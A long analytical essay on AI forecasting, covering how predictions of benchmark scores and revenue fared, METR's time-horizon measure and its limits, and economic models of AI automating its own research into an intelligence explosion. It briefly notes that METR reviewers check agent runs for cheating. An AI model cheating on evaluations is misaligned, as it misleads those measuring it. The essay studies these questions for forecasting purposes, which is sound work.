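| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |
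| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

He traces his low forecasts to two mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. When a low score is growing exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a two-point gain may soon be followed by a ten-point gain. Although he studies AI trends for a living, he made the same mistake of thinking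 in straight lines as the students estimating coronavirus cases.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. He finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had to correct herself even faster, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. In January 2026, the best model completed five-hour software tasks about half the time. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra guessed 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and thought there was only a one in five chance of more than about 40. In February, a new model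 reached about 12 hours. In March, she raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours.

METR's estimate for that model was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tests contain few tasks that long. Cotra relied more on the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 that would take a person over eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She dropped her January forecast before it had failed because she had concluded that ten more months of progress at the recent pace would far exceed it, and by then METR might have no tasks long enough to measure the difference.

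### Revenue

Revenue is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too little from AI outside a test. Even people who were unusually confident in AI made this mistake. In a survey at the end of 2024, 421 people forecast how AI would develop in 2025, and Epoch AI later scored their answers. The median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI was $16 billion. The result was $30.4 billion. (All these figures are annualised, meaning that they project a company's current monthly sales over a full year.)

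The forecasts were too low partly because the organisers had given respondents a revenue figure that was several months old. Many respondents also seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple. It grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, to $19.2 billion, would have given too low a forecast.

Revenue forecasts can also be too high, and Todd's $225 billion may turn out to be. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Companies that plan for this kind of growth can miss their own targets and still exceed almost everyone else's forecasts.

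### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. It includes many numbers so that people can check them later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story.

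Results varied between measures. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on a benchmark of real software faults would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's value rose to $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly higher, at $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method, and weighting each prediction equally gives 75%. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their overall figure to about 75% as more data arrived.

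The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but they thought it would more probably come later. The grading shows that events went more slowly than their fast scenario, which is less of a failure than it sounds because most of them half expected it.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. If that is right, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's boost to research five months ahead of the story. In February it had been one of the measures that lagged. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive model by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance of such a large boost by November. But METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

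Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in the survey of 421 people than the superforecasters had in the 2022 tournament.

| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
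| Mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high, and two were too low. Timing partly explains the FrontierMath forecast. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and that the model's score of 24% had already beaten the median forecast from people who answered earlier. People who answered later gave higher forecasts.

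These forecasters were not typical, since half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Most were also newcomers to AI. Nearly three quarters had worked on or studied it, and 80% of those had done so for five years or less. This is some evidence against the idea that newcomers underrate AI, but the organisers recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, which would attract enthusiasts. Respondents who expected machines to reach that level by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later.

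Most of the forecasts that were plainly too high came from company leaders. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single person during 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected agents to join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. Altman's miss fits Todd's rule that such promises come true late, since by August 2026 agents were doing more hours of work at Anthropic than its employees were. Amodei's forecast that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which Gizmodo reported in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, has another year to run.

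Older predictions failed by much wider margins. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them. A commenter on Todd's earlier article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, notes that Musk promised fully driverless cars within about a year in almost every year from 2015 to 2025. The commenter suspects that technology executives always predict a breakthrough the same number of years away. Alexander suspected AI researchers of the same habit, though the interval they predicted was too long, not too short like Musk's.

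### Abilities and their effects

Most forecasts that proved too low were about how well AI would do on tests. Forecasts of its effects on society have not tended to be too low. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The 421 forecasters predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. *2025 in AI predictions* records a claim, which proved false, that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

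AI revenue and the use of AI at work are partial exceptions, since both grew faster than forecast. But these are early effects, which can grow very quickly while the wider economy barely changes. Even if all of it came from American customers, revenue of $100 billion a year would be about a third of one per cent of US output. A forecaster could have been wrong by a factor of two about AI revenue and still have been right about economic growth.

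Forecasts of small social effects were also easy to get right, because large economies usually change little over a year or two. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. People who expect AI to have little effect for decades and people who expect upheaval in 2030 would both have predicted a quiet 2026, so we can't learn much from the quiet about which of them is right.

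### Could the scoring be misleading?

Whether forecasts look too low or too high can depend on which questions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger grades what it calls the loudest public predictions and finds that only one of the five settled so far came true, the Olympiad gold medal that superforecasters had thought unlikely. People who make loud predictions tend to expect dramatic change, so a collection of them will contain many that were too high. *2025 in AI predictions* also finds mostly overestimates and gives the same warning. Benchmark questions can make forecasts look too low, because AI companies train their models to do well on many of the tests that forecasters ask about. The best protection against both biases is to choose the questions in advance, as the 2022 tournament did, and its AI forecasts were still too low.

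Scoring before the deadline also makes forecasts look too low. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in July but can't prove too high until December. Todd scored several forecasts early. The survey of 421 people is fairer because Epoch AI waited for the year to end before scoring it. Its errors on benchmarks were smaller, with some forecasts too high and others too low. But early scoring can't explain a result of 94% on FrontierMath when Todd had forecast 32% and most others had forecast less.

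Hindsight has little effect on how we judge a forecast if people wrote down a number beforehand. It has more effect for milestones such as "write a good school essay", because Alexander and his fellow judges had to decide when AI had succeeded. A summary can also misreport what forecasters said. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, LEAP's organisers once presented a figure as the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, when they had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030.

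Many of the people who scored these forecasts have a stake in the result. Todd, Cotra and the *AI 2027* team had all argued publicly that advanced AI might come soon, and a record of underestimates supports that view. They could skew a close judgement, such as whether AI now writes 90% of code "in the relevant sense", but they have little room to skew a benchmark score or a sales figure. The *AI 2027* team also published a grade that made its own forecast look too fast.

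More seriously, the misses aren't independent. The Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems are all mathematics, so one run of fast progress in reasoning could have made every forecast about them too low. The record since 2022 may reflect only two surprises, which were how capable language models became around the time of ChatGPT and the faster improvement that began in 2024. Two surprises are enough reason to distrust the forecasters who missed both, but they don't establish that forecasts of AI will always be too low. Forecasters who now extrapolate the faster trend will overshoot if it slows.

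Many people would also do better to widen the ranges they forecast than to shift them. In late 2024 the researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right (Carlini, 2025). Some readers were sure AI would stay mediocre at these contests, and others were just as sure it would beat nearly everyone.

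AI may soon help to make these forecasts. In February 2026 the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. Several superforecasters objected that the benchmark favours AI because many of its questions concern weather, sport and financial data (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably matched skilled people on the benchmark. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In a separate contest that summer, ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval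 Summer 2026 Results*).

The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists gave it 9%, though only five specialists answered (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

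## How fast is AI improving, and do the measurements carry over to real work?

Forecasters who underestimated AI mostly underestimated its test scores, and it is hard to predict real-world effects from a test score. A rise from 60% to 80% on a benchmark doesn't tell an employer which jobs a model could take on. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer, so a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in ability.

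METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoids part of the problem by measuring AI in hours of human work. On this measure, AI is improving about tenfold a year at software tasks that have clear instructions and results a computer can check. AI does much worse on the work that AI companies give their own agents, and whether it is improving as fast on that work is disputed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

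An AI's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task the AI completes with a given success rate. The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure using a 50% success rate, and METR now also reports horizons for 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful workers' times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. The AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

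Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which measures how sharply success falls each time the length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half.

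The 80% horizon is the value of *t* that makes *p* equal 0.8, which happens when *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, *h* / *t* is 2^(1.39/0.6), or about 5. So a model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time will complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR (2026) assumed the same ratio in a role-play exercise in which its staff imagined working with AI that had a 50% horizon of 200 hours and an 80% horizon of 40 hours.

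On this curve, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

A 40-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking the model to retry a task it always fails doesn't help.

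### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's estimates of the growth rate depend on which models and tasks it includes. The first three rows below come from the original paper and from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more tasks.

| Estimate | Horizon doubles every | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original, models from 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
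| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last row comes from the 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. In May, METR had warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

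The exact length of any model's horizon is very uncertain. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. Changing the set of tasks cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) found that a model's results on very easy tasks strongly affect the slope, and that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the same model, its 80% horizon would be well over half of its 50% horizon, instead of a fifth.

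METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that lengthens or shortens every task by the same proportion moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional.

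A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to check how much harder tasks get for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the best models crossed most of the easy range, by METR's estimates. The growth since then, from one hour to about 40, should reflect a larger gain in ability than the earlier growth.

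### Extending the trend

The time-horizon chart has become one of the best-known arguments that advanced AI is close. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart many people's "first introduction" to the idea that AI will be a big deal. The chart is persuasive largely because people extend its trend line into the future.

The table below starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours. It also assumes that the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon.

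| Task length and success rate | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work, 50% | July 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One year of work, 50% | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| One year of work, 80% | April 2029 | July 2031 |

An error in the estimate of today's horizon would make little difference to these dates. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, every date in the middle column would be only about four months later. The growth rate matters much more, because a return to the older rate would delay a one-year horizon by about 20 months.

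It is unclear, however, what a one-year horizon would mean. Cotra points out that a one-hour job, such as finding a bug, can't be split among several people because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project can be split, and managers nearly always break a year-long project into smaller ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, so there may be few true year-long tasks to test an AI on.

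This could mean that AI handles very large projects earlier than the table suggests. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might take on a project of any size by dividing it among copies of itself. Cotra suspects this won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might be a two-month task. But she notes that by March agents had written a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer), which would take a person weeks or months. The best measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours. The compiler had an unusually precise specification, which suggests that how clearly people define a task can matter as much as its length.

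### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The day after METR's update, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that these extrapolations are badly wrong about real work. He compared them with figures OpenAI and Google released on how well AI does their own staff's work. For the benchmark half of the comparison, he took scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and converted them to METR horizons.

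At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The *AI 2027* scenario was off by more than 110 times in both cases. Naam also estimated that the best models had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

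Naam thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers, whereas real work is messy. METR broadly agrees. It warns that most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. METR also compares AI with a newcomer to a project, so a task it rates at 40 hours might take an experienced employee far less time. If OpenAI and Google estimated times for their own staff, part of the gap Naam describes comes from comparing newcomers' hours with experienced employees' hours.

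OpenAI's data support Naam on the direction of the gap. The company published them on 18 November in "The jagged frontier", the second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones.

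The size of the gap depends on the success rate, though. If agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. METR's is about a working week, or roughly 20 times as long. METR's 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon, or about eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam compares horizons at 80%, which roughly doubles the gap. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different months and perhaps different models, but they suggest that agents inside OpenAI fail at short tasks more often than METR's curve would predict.

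OpenAI had sounded more confident in September. The first instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail at half of all three-hour tasks, because the announcement describes some of its successes and the 46% figure is an average over many kinds of work. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge the results. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, likewise concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that people remain involved.

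### Three replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections to his argument. One is that the Epoch index may not convert well into time horizons. That would weaken his exact ratios, but the gap is still large in the rough comparison above, which uses METR's own result for GPT-6 Astra instead of the index.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, and it redacted most of the key evidence behind the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam calls this secrecy irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Public models give some idea of Anthropic's lead. On a test of freelance projects, its Claude Fable 5.2 succeeds about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra. If success on those projects followed METR's curve, Claude's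 horizon would be about three times as long, which is far too little to explain a gap of 30 or 40 times. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead.

The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to use data it can't open. If 15% of tasks were impossible, agents would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. With METR's slope of 0.6, this would cut the 80% horizon by four-fifths but the 50% horizon by only about a third. Impossible tasks could therefore explain why the gap is wider at 80%, but a 15% share would still leave a gap of around tenfold.

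For forecasting, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If real work always lagged benchmarks by a factor of 33 to 41, it would be just over five doublings behind, which AI would make up in about a year and a half at METR's latest rate. The dates in the table would then be too early by only about that much. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. If that continued, the extrapolated dates could be wrong by many years.

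Four months of data from one company is little evidence of a long-run trend, and there is reason to expect such data to understate progress. METR can give every new model the same tasks, but employees change what they ask for as agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work. If researchers keep giving agents harder jobs, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat while the agents get much better. OpenAI could settle this by running each new model on a fixed sample of real tasks from June.

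### Finished freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures performance on real work without relying on time horizons. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own older Claude Opus 5.5.

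A success rate can rise quickly in the middle of its range even when ability grows steadily, so the jump should be compared with what METR's trend would predict. At one doubling every 3.6 months, there would be about three and a half doublings between the two results. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, that would raise a success rate of 2.5% to about 17%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than that, and Fable 5.2 did much better. The slope for freelance projects may be different, but these results give no sign that progress on paid work has been slower than on METR's tests.

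This counts against the idea that AI is improving quickly only on artificial tests. But freelance projects resemble METR's tasks in that an outsider can complete them from a written brief, without knowing much about the client's organisation. An employee's work often depends on old conversations, unwritten preferences and colleagues who have to agree. The index is therefore better evidence about work that firms could already outsource than about work they keep in-house. Even on freelance projects, the best agent falls short of the professional more than half the time, so a client would need someone to check its work.

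### Work that needs judgment

AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, partly because of how companies train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check millions of attempts at a proof or a piece of code. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

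Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other work might not have seen the same acceleration. It found no comparable speed-up on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had too little early data to be sure. Still, *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons on the benchmark doubled about every five months from 2023 to early 2026. It puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate for the same model. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ widely, and it expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

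In its November update, METR tested models' judgment directly. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", said the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

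Models have also improved somewhat at designing tests. METR now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That is hard to reconcile with the staff finding none of the designs useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. An expert has to read each attempt, and experts can disagree, so METR can't collect enough results to fit a reliable curve.

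The measured trend therefore covers work that a capable stranger could do from written instructions and that someone could check fairly easily, such as fixing a known fault in a program. The freelance results suggest that the trend also extends to many commissioned projects outside software, even when a person has to judge the result. There is good evidence that AI does much worse on work inside an organisation than on benchmarks, but not yet enough to tell how quickly it is catching up. There is no reliable growth rate for AI's ability to decide which problems are worth working on, so a forecaster who applies METR's doubling time to that work is guessing.

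## Could AI speed up its own development?

Extending a trend into the future assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue to drive it in much the same way. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving AI. If AI takes over that work and does it faster, progress could exceed every projection based on past trends. This is the main reason people give for expecting sudden change.

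In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the argument relies on each machine building the next. Good gave a reason to think the machines would keep improving, but not that they would improve faster and faster. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process could slow down instead.

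AI researchers still disagree about whether AI could speed up its own development. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, even though one of the field's largest conferences now has a workshop on recursive self-improvement.

Recent work mostly considers an explosion in software alone, meaning the algorithms, training data and code that determine how much a company gets out of its chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain that software might come first because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Jack Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

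### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Most of these papers start from a model that economists use for research in general:

*g* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

Here *g* is the growth rate of AI software, *E* is research effort, and *A* is the level of the software. In the simplest version, *A* is the amount of useful work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Economists usually assume it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

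While people do the research, better software doesn't add researchers, so growth slows as *A* rises unless companies keep hiring. But once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. Effort then rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller.

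Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When the software doubles, so does research effort, which makes progress 52% faster (2^0.6 is 1.52). Ideas have also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 1.32 (2^0.4). Overall, progress is 15% faster. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next takes about 10.4. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6 instead, the second doubling takes 13.8 months.

| Doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
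|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

At a steady 12 months per doubling, ten doublings would take ten years. The three cases look much more alike at the start. After three doublings, the accelerating case is only four and a half months ahead of steady growth, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds randomness to the model partly to study how early an observer could tell accelerating growth from steady growth.

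In the accelerating case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. AI would run into some physical or practical limit first, and the model would stop applying. The model could still accurately describe several years in which AI improved enormously.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

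In most fields, research gets harder over time. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken more and more researchers. The model accounts for this with β. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are strong enough to outweigh the growth in AI's research effort. Researchers express this balance as the ratio λ/β, or *r*, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

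Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. For two of the areas, however, the 90% range includes values well below 1, which would mean that progress fades.

To estimate how fast an explosion might be, Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. They started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software already improves training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster, so AI would improve as much in five weeks as it does in a year today.

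The average λ is surprisingly high. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which contradicts the usual assumption that added researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, reaching ten times the pace would take about 23 months instead of 17, which is still extremely fast.

The calculation is also cautious in that it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in research effort when AI first matches expert researchers. That jump could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI used about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.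 The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

A more serious problem is that Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when AI companies were also rapidly increasing their computing power. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. If the chips accounted for half the progress, all three central estimates of *r* would drop below 1. The evidence on diminishing returns is therefore compatible with an explosion but too weak to show that one would happen.

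### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, usually small ones, and seeing what works. The simple model of AI speeding up its own development leaves out the computing power this takes. A million automated researchers sharing the chips used by a thousand people would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Suppose that research effort depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling only the researchers multiplies effort by the square root of two. With the number of chips fixed, the λ of 0.6 in the earlier example effectively falls to 0.3. That is less than the β of 0.4, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first took 12 months, the next would take 12.9 and the one after that 13.8. In the simple model, AI that was just as good at research would have caused an explosion.

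But better software might also let companies run experiments with less computing power. If a company can train the same small model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. In the example, that would return λ to its original value, which would restore the acceleration.

Whether this helps depends on how large the experiments have to be. An efficiency gain that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets the company train a more powerful main model. If experiments have to grow in step with the main model, their larger size cancels the savings, and the company can't run any more of them. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible in that case.

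The evidence is mixed on whether AI could speed up its own development. Experiments on small models may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already predict some results from very small tests, and automated researchers might improve these predictions. AI might also waste fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully, or find improvements that don't need experiments at all. The best evidence would be companies' records of the size of their experiments over the past few years and how well the small ones predicted the results of the large ones.

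Data could be a similar bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for such text where a computer can check the results, as in much AI research, but biology needs laboratory work. In an explosion, AI might therefore far surpass people at AI research well before it does so at medicine.

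### Research that still needs people

In July 2026, Tom Davidson and three colleagues published a model of both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues say its main result is that an explosion is possible in principle even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided that automation of both kinds of research advances quickly enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else down.

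Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates how fast progress must be. The paper splits the simple model's single software level into efficiency, which is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. In the simple model, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

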